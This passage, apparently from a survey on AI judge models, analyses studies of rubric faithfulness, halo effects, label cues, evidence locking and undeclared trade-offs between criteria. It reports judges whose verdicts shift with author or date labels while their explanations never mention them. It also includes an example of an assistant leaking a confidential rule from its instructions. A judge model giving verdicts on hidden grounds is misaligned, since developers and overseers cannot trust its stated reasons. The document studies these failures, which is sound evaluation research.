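On SummEval, a set of news summaries, reversal lowered Gemma-4-31B's self-agreement by about 17 points, from 97.7% in ordinary runs to 80.8%. It lowered GPT-5.4's by only about 4 points, from 86.2% to a similar 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, $\Delta$ exceeded the researchers' tolerance of 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations. For GPT-5.4 it ranged from 0 on JudgeBench to 15.5 points on MT-Bench, whose ten-point scale makes exact agreement harder.

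These results concern the part of control that requires a verdict to stay the same when only the rubric's form changes. They also show that GPT-5.4 usually used the score descriptions, because it had to output a different number to express the same judgment. But it could have done this while applying its own idea of a coherent summary, since the definition of coherence never changed. To test whether it applies the rubric's definition or its own, the researchers would have to keep the numbering and reverse the definition.

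## Influences on the verdict other than the stated criteria

A judge model can pass every criterion swap and still give credit for something that no criterion mentions, such as the warmth of a reply about painkillers. To detect this, some researchers check whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the criteria, while others add irrelevant information to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. Most attempts to prevent it restrict what the judge reads at each step or make it collect evidence before it states a preference.

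### Predicting the verdict from the criterion scores

In Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, a judge compares each answer from the model being tested with an answer from a fixed baseline model. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) gave four judges a rubric for this benchmark that covered correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compares the two answers on each criterion and then gives an overall verdict, using the same five-level scale each time, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

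If the criteria determine the verdict, the five criterion scores should predict it. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall verdicts:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is that criterion's weight, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the weighted scores don't predict. The unexplained variance is the share of the variance in the verdicts that comes from $\epsilon_i$. It is 0% if the verdict is always the same weighted sum of the scores, and 100% if the scores don't help predict the verdict. The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, which could capture more complex patterns, such as a judge whose verdict depends on style only when both answers are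 correct. That version explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance.

The table gives the unexplained variance under the better of the two versions. The last column is the share of criterion scores that the researchers' program couldn't extract from the judge's output. A range means the researchers ran the judge on two different sets of models.

| Judge | Thinking mode | Unexplained variance (%) | Failed extractions (%) |
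|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | no | 44.6 | 8.0 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 51.9 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | no | 60.0–60.6 | 0.8–5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | yes | 70.8 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | no | 87.4–90.5 | 13.5–16.7 |

When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without thinking, its five scores barely predicted the verdict it wrote a few lines later. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges do not apply rubrics as instructed.

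However, the regression uses the same weights for every question, even though the judges were instructed to consider, after scoring the criteria, how much each one should count for the task and subject. For instance, they had to consider whether factual accuracy mattered more than style. A judge that followed this instruction perfectly would therefore look unfaithful in the test.

An extreme case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a single criterion decides each question, that each of $k$ criteria does so equally often, and that the scores are equally spread, with correlation $\rho$ between any two criteria. The best fixed weights are then $1/k$ each, and

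$$\text{unexplained share} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)(1 - \rho)$$

With five unrelated criteria this is 80%, even though the judge never used anything outside the rubric. Most figures in the table therefore don't prove a leak. DeepSeek-R1-32B without thinking exceeds 80%, and no sensible weighting would be as extreme as this one.

The study also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which makes the reweighing explanation less likely. If that holds for individual comparisons, the formula gives at most 5.6%, and reweighing explains very little. But the correlations may describe how whole models ranked on each criterion. Single answers could then vary much more, and reweighing could still matter. Feuer and colleagues also describe fitting separate weights for clusters of similar questions, which would be a fairer test, but their main score uses one set of weights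 throughout.

The program recorded failed extractions as ties, which can also worsen the regression's fit. If every score in a judgment fails, they all become ties and fit well, but the fit suffers when only some fail. GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety score, for example, failed 33.1% of the time, and its correctness score only 0.12%. Still, failures don't explain the overall pattern. About 60% of the variance was unexplained for QwQ-32B on two sets of models, although its failure rate was 5.2% on one and 0.8% on the other.

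Some of the unexplained variance may also be random rather than bias, so that the same judge would decide differently on another run. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into one rating per model, and the criteria explain 99.8% of the variance in those ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. The high figure might also mean that much of the noise cancels out over 500 questions. The noise would then be less harmful in a ranking of models than in training, where each verdict is a reward for a particular answer.

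### The halo effect

Correlations as high as 0.93 suggest a halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. People who rate someone on several qualities tend to let a general impression influence every rating. Similarly, a judge model might give a reply about a painkiller full marks for warning about alcohol because the reply is kind, even though it only says "take care".

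The halo effect and high unexplained variance are different problems. If a judge formed one impression and copied it into all six scores, any one of the scores would predict the verdict exactly, and the unexplained variance would be zero. GPT-4o-mini's relatively low figure is therefore not evidence that it applied five separate criteria. A halo effect would not produce DeepSeek-R1-32B's figure.

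The criteria may also correlate for legitimate reasons. One set of tested models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a far better model will usually be better on most criteria. The rubric's definitions also overlap. They describe short answers as typically scoring higher on both correctness and conciseness, and they count following style instructions as part of correctness. To separate a halo effect from real correlation, researchers would need answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as correct but rambling answers.

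### Cues that no criterion mentions

A more direct way to find influences outside the stated criteria is to add one deliberately. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models to choose between two responses after adding a sentence about each. For example, one sentence might be "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", while the other dated Response 2 to 1950. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again. Since the responses themselves stayed the same, any consistent preference for the one labelled as newer must come from the label.

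They used six kinds of cue: the source (human, human expert, language model or unknown), the date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The responses were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. For the date cue, the measure was

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{1 new, 2 old}) - P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{1 old, 2 new})$$

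The paper describes this shift as the share of verdicts that change, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 20 of 100 pairs flipped towards the newer response and 5 towards the older one, 25 verdicts would have changed, but the shift would be only 15 points. The figures are therefore lower limits on the share of verdicts that changed.

The researchers also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the cue. These are the results for stories, with shifts in percentage points towards the label shown:

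| Judge | Shift to "2025" | Explanations citing date (%) | Shift to "educated" | Explanations citing education (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku very strongly preferred stories labelled as recent, but its explanations never mentioned the date. The judges also preferred stories labelled as human-written to those labelled as machine-written, by 7 to 45 points. Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects in no consistent direction.

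The judges generally cited the cues more often when explaining verdicts on ELI5 answers, but the increase was large for only two of them. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its ELI5 explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 46%, while the other four judges never did. Mentioning a cue wasn't a reliable sign that it had influenced the verdict. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed either model's verdicts.

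The output format may partly explain why the judges so rarely mention the cue. The prompt asks for the chosen response first, then a brief explanation of why it is better, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. The low rates show that explanations written after a verdict are incomplete, but a judge that reasons before its verdict might mention the cue more often. All six models are also several generations old.

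Some of the cues could also be evidence about a stated criterion. The ELI5 prompt told judges to consider correctness and clarity, and a judge that can't check a scientific claim might reasonably trust a recent answer more than one from 1950. This justification for the shift is weaker for stories, where several of the largest shifts occurred. Even for factual answers, someone who wants answers judged only on their text would count the shift as a leak.

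Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons, as DeLucia and colleagues did with clinicians, might not reveal these influences. If a judge picks a reply because of its label and then praises its accuracy, its explanation may match the clinician's. Swapping the labels exposes the influence without relying on the explanation. Developers can leave labels out of the prompt, as *BenGER* does, but they can't remove a feature such as tone so easily, because it is part of the text that the judge has to read.

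### Locking the evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, try to prevent leaks by controlling the order in which a judge works. Their method has three steps. The judge first writes a short note on each answer for each criterion, quoting the passages that support it, and gives no scores or preference. These notes are then final. Next, the judge scores each answer on each criterion using only the notes. Finally, it adds up the scores and ranks the answers. If $n_{i,c}$ is the note on answer $s_i$ for criterion $c$, the score is

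$$\text{score}_c(s_i) = f_c\big(\text{lock}(n_{i,c})\big)$$

For the painkiller question, the note on reply A's dose information would include the quote "four a day at most", and the note on reply B's would record that the reply gives no limit. The judge would then have to score B's dose information from a note that contains nothing about the reply's kind tone.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this evidence locking with two simpler protocols. In one, the judge says which answer is better and explains why. In the other, the prompt also names four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, they compared two paraphrased summaries of the same document from the same language model, so neither summary was clearly better. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older,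 extractive program, which builds a summary from sentences in the source.

In one test, the judges gave a verdict with the labels the wrong way round, and the researchers then corrected the labels. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed after the correction:

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria named | Evidence locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
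| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Much of this large difference may come from ties. With no labels, the locked judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties. That was usually right, since two human annotators marked 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs as ties. But a locked judge that keeps answering "tie" looks stable whether or not it read the evidence carefully. Judges giving a direct verdict never called a tie, even though the printed prompt allowed it, so on every pair they had a preference that they could later revise.

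Locking kept those ties stable when labels appeared. Judges with named criteria rated 71% to 84% of pairs as ties without labels, but only 8% to 22% with correct labels, while the locked judges' tie rates barely changed. Locking didn't prevent every revision, though. Gemma-2-9B had preferred one answer in only 77 of 1,000 pairs with the wrong labels, but its 22% revision rate means that about 220 verdicts changed after the correction. At least 143 of those must have changed from ties to preferences. The tests also don't show whether a locked judge can still detect when one answer is better.

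It isn't clear that the labels' content caused the revisions under the other protocols. Mistral-7B, giving direct verdicts, preferred the first summary in all 1,000 pairs with correct labels and in all 1,000 with the labels reversed. It then changed 76% of its verdicts when the researchers corrected the labels. It may have treated the correction as a hint that its verdict was wrong, in the way that some models abandon a right answer when a user objects. (Another table in the paper gives different results for reversed labels, so these counts may contain errors.)

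### Naming criteria without locking

Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text and, in a separate test, rewrote one in a more confident tone without changing its facts. Padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary when the judge gave a direct verdict, 9% to 14% when the prompt named criteria, and 0% to 2% with evidence locking. The results for confident tone were almost identical, at 4% to 11%, 8% to 14%, and 0% to 2% respectively.

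Naming criteria seems to have made these judges slightly more responsive to length and tone than giving them no criteria at all. The effect of length is odd because conciseness was one of the four criteria, so redundant text should have counted against a summary. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that confident phrasing earns too much credit under criteria such as fluency. Similarly, a judge might count padding as completeness, so that the criterion would appear to justify a preference the judge already had.

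The result is tentative because the ranges overlap and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The criteria-only prompt is also weaker than its description. The paper calls the protocol structured chain-of-thought and describes judges scoring each criterion before they decide, but the printed template requires only a verdict followed by an explanation of two to four sentences. A judge using it would write nothing about the criteria until after it had chosen. The comparison therefore shows the effect of listing criteria in a prompt, not of having a judge work through them one by one.

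The printed template for evidence locking tells the judge to score from the notes alone, but the document, both summaries and their labels are still in the prompt, so the judge could still use them. A stricter version would give the notes to a new model call that contains neither the summaries nor the labels. Even then, the model that wrote the notes would have read everything. If it preferred summary B, it could quote B's best passages and A's worst, and the model scoring the notes could not detect the selection.

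### One criterion per call

Separate model calls can enforce some restrictions that an instruction can't. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model on tasks and rubrics it wrote itself, with the same model judging its responses. Each judging call contains the task, the response and one criterion. The prompt tells the judge to ignore every other quality of the response, write one to four sentences of reasoning, and finish with a pass or fail. The judge doesn't receive the reasoning that the model wrote before its response, so persuasive reasoning there can't influence the verdict.

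In one task, a research assistant system has permission to use old data for a single analysis but not to keep it. One criterion requires the assistant to deliver the analysis, and another requires it not to keep the data. The assistant could deliver an excellent analysis and still keep the data. A judge scoring both criteria in one output might then score the data criterion too leniently because the analysis was good. With separate calls, the prompt for the data criterion doesn't include the verdict on the analysis.

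A program then combines the verdicts. If $v_{i}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the rubric reward for $M$ criteria is

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i$$

The judge never gives an overall verdict, which prevents the kind of reweighing that complicated Feuer and colleagues' regression. The program records an unreadable verdict as an error, not as a pass.

Zhang and colleagues multiply this reward by a second one, which measures how well the response follows a general document about how the model should behave. The judge again reads one section per call, but it first decides whether the section is relevant, and the average excludes irrelevant sections. This gives the judge some influence over which criteria apply. A response that satisfies nine of ten relevant sections scores 0.9, but it would score 1.0 if the judge called the failed section irrelevant. The hospital's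 pharmacist could avoid this by deciding in advance which sections apply to each type of question.

### Separate and joint judging compared

Two other studies have tested newer judges on separate criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 items that each pair a long output with one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400 tokens. Judges are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing would score 50%.

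The best judges did about as well as people when given one criterion at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports, where the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding records, compared with 90.5% for the annotators. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on reports, hardly better than guessing, so isolating a criterion doesn't help a judge that can't apply it. Peng and colleagues find that checking several criteria in one call saves computation but lowers accuracy.

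Something outside a criterion can affect the verdict even when the judge sees only that criterion. In one example, a user asks a coding assistant to reveal a secret key. The assistant refuses, but it also discloses a confidential rule from its instructions. The criterion asks only whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing those instructions. The judge answers yes, because the assistant refused to reveal secrets. The prompt contained no other criterion that could have caused this mistake. The judge seems to have given the assistant credit for the refusal, which the criterion didn't mention.

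The other study gives less reason to expect a large benefit from separate calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary judge models with decision models, which read a whole rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The decision models were Jev, a commercial product, and Perplexity's Decider. The ordinary judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which judged either one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. The test covered 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels.

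Switching between separate and joint judging changed the numbers but none of the main conclusions. In both modes, the decision models could often replace the ordinary judges, and the two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. These conclusions are about how the judges compare with one another, so they don't rule out a moderate gain in accuracy from separate calls. The gain may also depend on the length of the material, since a judge checking eight criteria against a 49,000-token coding record has far more to keep track of than one checking them against a short chat reply.

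Rao and Callison-Burch note that judging each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost by much less. They recommend no particular change to rubrics, but they keep separate judging as their main mode because earlier research on people and models suggests a risk of halo effects.

### Leaks that isolation can and cannot close

Scoring each criterion in a separate call stops the judge's written verdict on one criterion from affecting its verdict on another. Using a program to add up the scores stops the judge from changing the weights as it goes, although a written rubric can leave other trade-offs between criteria unstated. Leaving author labels out of the prompt removes their direct influence, and judging one answer at a time removes the effect of answer order.

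None of this removes the influence of the answer's other qualities, because the judge has to read the whole answer. Reply B's kind tone can still raise its score on the dose limit, even in a call that contains only the dose criterion. Feuer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models stayed much the same. If the rankings on different criteria were nearly identical in joint judging, they must therefore have remained similar in separate judging. Either the better models were better on all three criteria, or a general impression of each answer still influenced the separate scores.

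The pharmacist could also combine separate calls with evidence locking. One call would copy every passage about dosage from the reply, and a second would receive only those passages and the dose criterion, so B's tone elsewhere in the reply couldn't affect the second call's verdict. But if the first call missed the sentence "four a day at most", the second would mark a good answer as failing. This also wouldn't work for criteria that depend on the whole reply, such as conciseness or consideration for the patient.

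Isolating a criterion does not help when the judge applies its own unstated standard to it. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on criteria with several ordered levels, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of the seven sets of texts with such criteria, Jev and all three ordinary judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. The researchers suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. For example, a judge might reserve the top level for perfect work, while the human raters gave it to anything good. Such a convention would affect every call equally, however little else the call contained.

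When Jev was most confident and wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Jev had read the whole rubric and written no reasoning, while the judges in this comparison read one criterion at a time and did reason, so the shared errors can't come only from joint judging or from the reasoning trace. Some may reflect faulty human labels, which would make sound judges look wrong together. The Decider was a partial exception. On a set of essays by language learners, one version of it matched the human label 51.0% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another (51.4%), while the three ordinary judges matched it 14.1% to 29.8% of the time.

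Ordinary accuracy might not reveal a standard that the judges share. On one of the study's sets of long answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that.

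## What a written criterion leaves to its reader

When a rubric doesn't define how good an answer must be to earn the top score, the judge has to fill that gap itself, for example by reserving the score for perfect work. A more detailed rubric would leave a smaller gap. There is also an argument that no rubric could close the gap entirely. If that is right, a judge's criteria can't be completely separated from its reasoning.

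### The argument for impossibility

The version below is a reconstruction that combines points from Lewis Carroll on logic, Ludwig Wittgenstein on language and H. L. A. Hart on law.

1. To apply a criterion, a judge has to decide whether an answer meets it.
2. For some answers, the criterion's text doesn't settle that decision.
3. A further rule might settle it, but the judge has to apply that rule too, and its text will also leave some decisions open.
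4. To reach a verdict, the judge has to settle whatever the text leaves open.
5. The standard behind the verdicts therefore comes partly from the judge, and no written criteria can contain all of it.

Suppose a reply about the painkiller says only "One every six hours". A patient could work out that this means four a day, but the reply doesn't give that number, so it is unclear whether it states the dose limit. The hospital's pharmacist could add a rule that a reply states the limit only if it gives a maximum number of tablets per day. But the next reply might say "Two at breakfast, two at bedtime and none in between". That adds up to four, and someone still has to decide whether it gives a maximum.

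Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) supports the claim that text leaves some cases open. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart called this property of general terms open texture. He also thought that rules have plenty of clear cases, so his view supports only the claim that some cases are open.

The point about further rules comes from Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept another rule, that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but the Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding rules forever without success, because writing down a rule is different from acting on it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein added that people can make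 any action fit a rule if they interpret the rule suitably. He thought this meant that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, not that rules are empty, and that people show this grasp in what they do when they follow the rule.

### How much the text leaves open

Some criteria leave the judge almost nothing to decide. If an advertisement may have at most 100 characters, a program can count them, as ReVeR's judge does for word limits. Whoever wrote the program had to decide whether spaces count, but they did so before it checked any advertisement. The regress stops there, because a computer can run the program without another rule for how to run it.

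Code can still implement the wrong reading of a criterion. The practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study were checking a system that extracts well-known names from tweets, and they all wanted its output to contain no hashtags. One meant that the system shouldn't extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike". Another wanted it to extract Nike and drop the symbol. Both received the same program, which only checked for the symbol, so it matched the second person's grades and not the first's. The program didn't express what the first person meant, even though it was separate from any judge's reasoning.

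Criteria in ordinary language can leave much more open to interpretation. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five open-weight models judge whether replies from real chats complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies. For two rules, including one that requires replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed on more than 85%.

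These rules are far vaguer than "states the dose limit", and many have no obvious bearing on an ordinary chat. A reply about a spreadsheet formula gives no evidence either way about a desire to benefit humanity, so the models may have disagreed about whether such a reply complies with that rule. Some disagreements may also be mistakes.

He and colleagues then tested whether rewording a rule could reduce the disagreement. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, twelve different instructions for interpreting rules, such as reading them narrowly or broadly. If $p$ is the share of the twelve readings under which a reply complies, the disagreement is

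$$D = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The disagreement score is 0 when all twelve readings agree, 1 when they split evenly, and about 0.41 when one differs from the other eleven. For the five reworded rules, average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Adding text can therefore greatly reduce disagreement, even if it can never eliminate it. However, all twelve readings came from one model, so the result doesn't show that different models would agree.

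Part of the improvement may come from making the rules easier to satisfy. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revised one only forbids replies to "promote or condone" them. The spreadsheet reply clearly meets the revised rule, but arguably not the original. (The paper's discussion of this example describes the two wordings the other way round.) Seven people checked the revisions for changes in meaning, and He and colleagues kept those in which most of the seven saw no substantial change. The researchers also warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

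Another experiment tested several instructions about how to read a rule, each given to all five models. The instructions generally reduced disagreement on the five rules that had caused the most, although only a few reduced it on the rule about humanity's benefit. Each instruction is itself a further rule of the kind the regress concerns, so the models had to interpret it too, but the instructions still helped in practice.

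### Ambiguous terms and vague terms

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a term can leave a decision open. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, like "tall", has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Defining a term can remove its ambiguity but often leaves it vague. The pharmacist can settle an ambiguity by specifying that "dose limit" means tablets and not milligrams. But if she requires the reply to state the limit "prominently", no definition is likely to settle every case.

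Gur-Arieh and colleagues' paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. One of its examples is a rubric OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Different political traditions understand these terms differently, so the judge has to choose an interpretation. Its score then looks like a neutral application of the rubric, which makes the choice hard to see or contest.

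They also criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement between judges as noise. They think disagreement about humanity's benefit shows that reasonable people hold different positions, and that agreement among the models might be worse because it would hide the choice. This is a good objection to silent agreement, but it applies less to rewording, which puts the choice into text that people can dispute. It also matters little for a dose limit, where the pharmacist has the authority to pick one reading and no one loses much if she does.

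A judge could avoid choosing by reporting that the criterion doesn't settle the case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. The pharmacist could use a similar system to find replies like "One every six hours". But the judge would still have to separate clear cases from unclear ones, and it would miss an unclear case if it gave the same verdict under every paraphrase.

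The argument therefore rules out complete separation for criteria that need interpretation, but it doesn't show how much the judge contributes. That contribution also needn't come from the reasoning trace. A judge may settle unclear cases by latent criteria, which could be the same for every answer. It could also settle them in favour of answers it already prefers, which would be more harmful. For example, it might accept "follow the packet" as stating the dose limit in a kind reply but reject the same words in a curt one. Its reasoning would cite only the pharmacist's criterion, even though the verdict depended on the reply's warmth.

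### Trade-offs that the rubric doesn't declare

A rubric can also leave a verdict open when every score is certain. Suppose answer A scores 5 on safety and 2 on concision, while answer B scores 3 and 5. If safety has weight $w$ and concision has the rest, the totals are

$$A = 5w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 3w, \qquad B = 3w + 5(1-w) = 5 - 2w$$

A wins only if $2 + 3w > 5 - 2w$, so safety must have more than 60% of the weight. With equal weights, B wins by 4 to 3.5. With 70% on safety, A wins by 4.1 to 3.6. A rubric that lists the two criteria without weights does not determine the winner, so a judge that names one has supplied the trade-off itself.

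Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't declare the trade-off. They count a verdict as supported by the rubric only if every weighting that the rubric allows gives the same winner. If $x$ lists A's lead over B on each criterion and $W$ is the set of allowed weightings, the rubric supports A when

$$\min_{w \in W} \; w \cdot x > 0$$

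The pharmacist therefore doesn't need exact weights. A's lead is $5w - 3$. If she allows safety any weight from 65% to 90%, the lead ranges from 0.25 to 1.5, so A always wins. If she allows 50% to 70%, it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the rubric doesn't determine which answer wins.

To test whether judges respect this limit, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench. In its main test, judges received a list instead of the answers themselves. For each of five criteria, the list showed whether answer A was ahead, answer B was ahead or the two were equal. Under the prompt's rules, judges could name a winner only if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, they had to reply that the comparison was undetermined. The prompt also banned made-up weights and majority votes.

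Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, correctly judged all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict, but often still named a winner on the 1,345 pairs that had one. The last column of the table shows how often a judge chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the labels A and B.

| Judge | Named a winner (%) | Same answer in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1 | 13.1 |
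| Qwen3-8B | 25.7 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4 | 12.3 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6 | 4.6 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8 | 0.0 |

The models made 577 consistent choices in total, and every one went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria. The judges were in effect using the majority rule that the prompt banned, but only a minority of the unsupported verdicts fit this pattern. GLM-4-9B chose the same position in both orders for 766 pairs, so most of its 81.1% reflects a preference for a position rather than a hidden trade-off.

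Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in this setting. In a related test with every possible combination of five results, three models with reasoning enabled broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. A short program could also apply the rule without error, and Pan and colleagues recommend using one for this step.

Judges did worse when they read real text without a stated trade-off. GPT-6.1-sol read the actual question and answers for 200 conflicts and judged each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt didn't specify a trade-off, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption its verdict required. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. Someone who asks for the better answer may want the judge to weigh the criteria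 itself, but the pharmacist can't check or correct the trade-off unless the judge states how it weighed them.

Even an explicit rule didn't make judges agree with people about when a conflict existed. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, in which four people agreed that each answer was better than the other in some respect. With the rule in its prompt, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because its own scores showed no conflict in those cases. The sample is small, but it shows that a rule for combining scores doesn't determine the scores themselves.

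Developers can close part of this gap by declaring a range of weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare answers on four criteria and choose an overall winner. A rule that picks a winner only if it trails on no criterion decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Allowing each criterion 20% to 40% of the weight raised this to 80.5%. The added verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the stricter rule's verdicts. Another version, which allowed the criterion covering safety up to 55% of the weight, left undecided all 238 comparisons in which one answer led on the other three criteria but trailed on safety, as a hospital would probably want.

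Some people's trade-offs may not fit any fixed weights. Pan and colleagues inferred weights for 80 people in MultiPref from up to four of each person's earlier choices. For two of them, no set of weights could produce their choices.

### Whether judges fill the gaps alike

The gap would matter less if all competent judges filled it in the same way. The criteria would then transfer between judges even though their text didn't settle every case. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with GER-Eval, a framework in which one model writes a rubric and other models apply it.

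GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B each wrote rubrics for conversational replies and for summaries of biomedical papers. The table gives the judges' agreement on each rubric's criteria as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges give identical scores and around 0 when their scores are unrelated.

| Rubric written by | Text | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | conversation | 0.73 (relevance) | 0.81 (fluency) |
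| GPT-4o | conversation | 0.40 (creativity) | 0.78 (depth) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | biomedical | −0.02 (clarity) | 0.19 (completeness) |
| GPT-4o | biomedical | 0.00 (terminology use) | 0.19 (relevance) |

Siro and colleagues conclude that rubrics transfer well in conversation but poorly in specialised subjects. The result for conversation is weaker than they describe in the text. They report agreement of about 0.7 to 0.8 for both rubrics, but agreement is below 0.7 on five of GPT-4o's seven criteria, including humour (0.49) and politeness (0.60).

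They attribute the low biomedical figures to differences in the models' factual knowledge. That could explain the disagreement about accuracy and terminology, but a judge doesn't need much medical knowledge to assess concision, and agreement on that criterion was only 0.02. Agreement would also be low if the summaries were all about equally concise, because there would be little real difference to agree on. The judges may also have had different standards. Most models were fairly consistent with themselves on these summaries. Each model applied its own rubrics with and without example scores, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.53 to 0.71 for four of the five models and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini. This is a different measure from the one in the table, so the comparison is only suggestive.

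All of these models are old by 2026 standards. On criteria with several levels, the newer judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested agreed more with one another than with people. Newer models may therefore be more alike in what they add to a rubric, but they may not add what its author would have.

People also differ. In MultiPref, each person scores two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then chooses an overall winner. Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to these scores. The result contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the rule used that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the three other people. The gap was similar, on a slightly smaller set, when the rule used one other person's scores instead of an average. Some of the gap may arise because people adjust their criterion scores to match the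 answer they already prefer. Even so, there may be no single human reading of "helpful" for a judge to match.

### Edits that change more than intended

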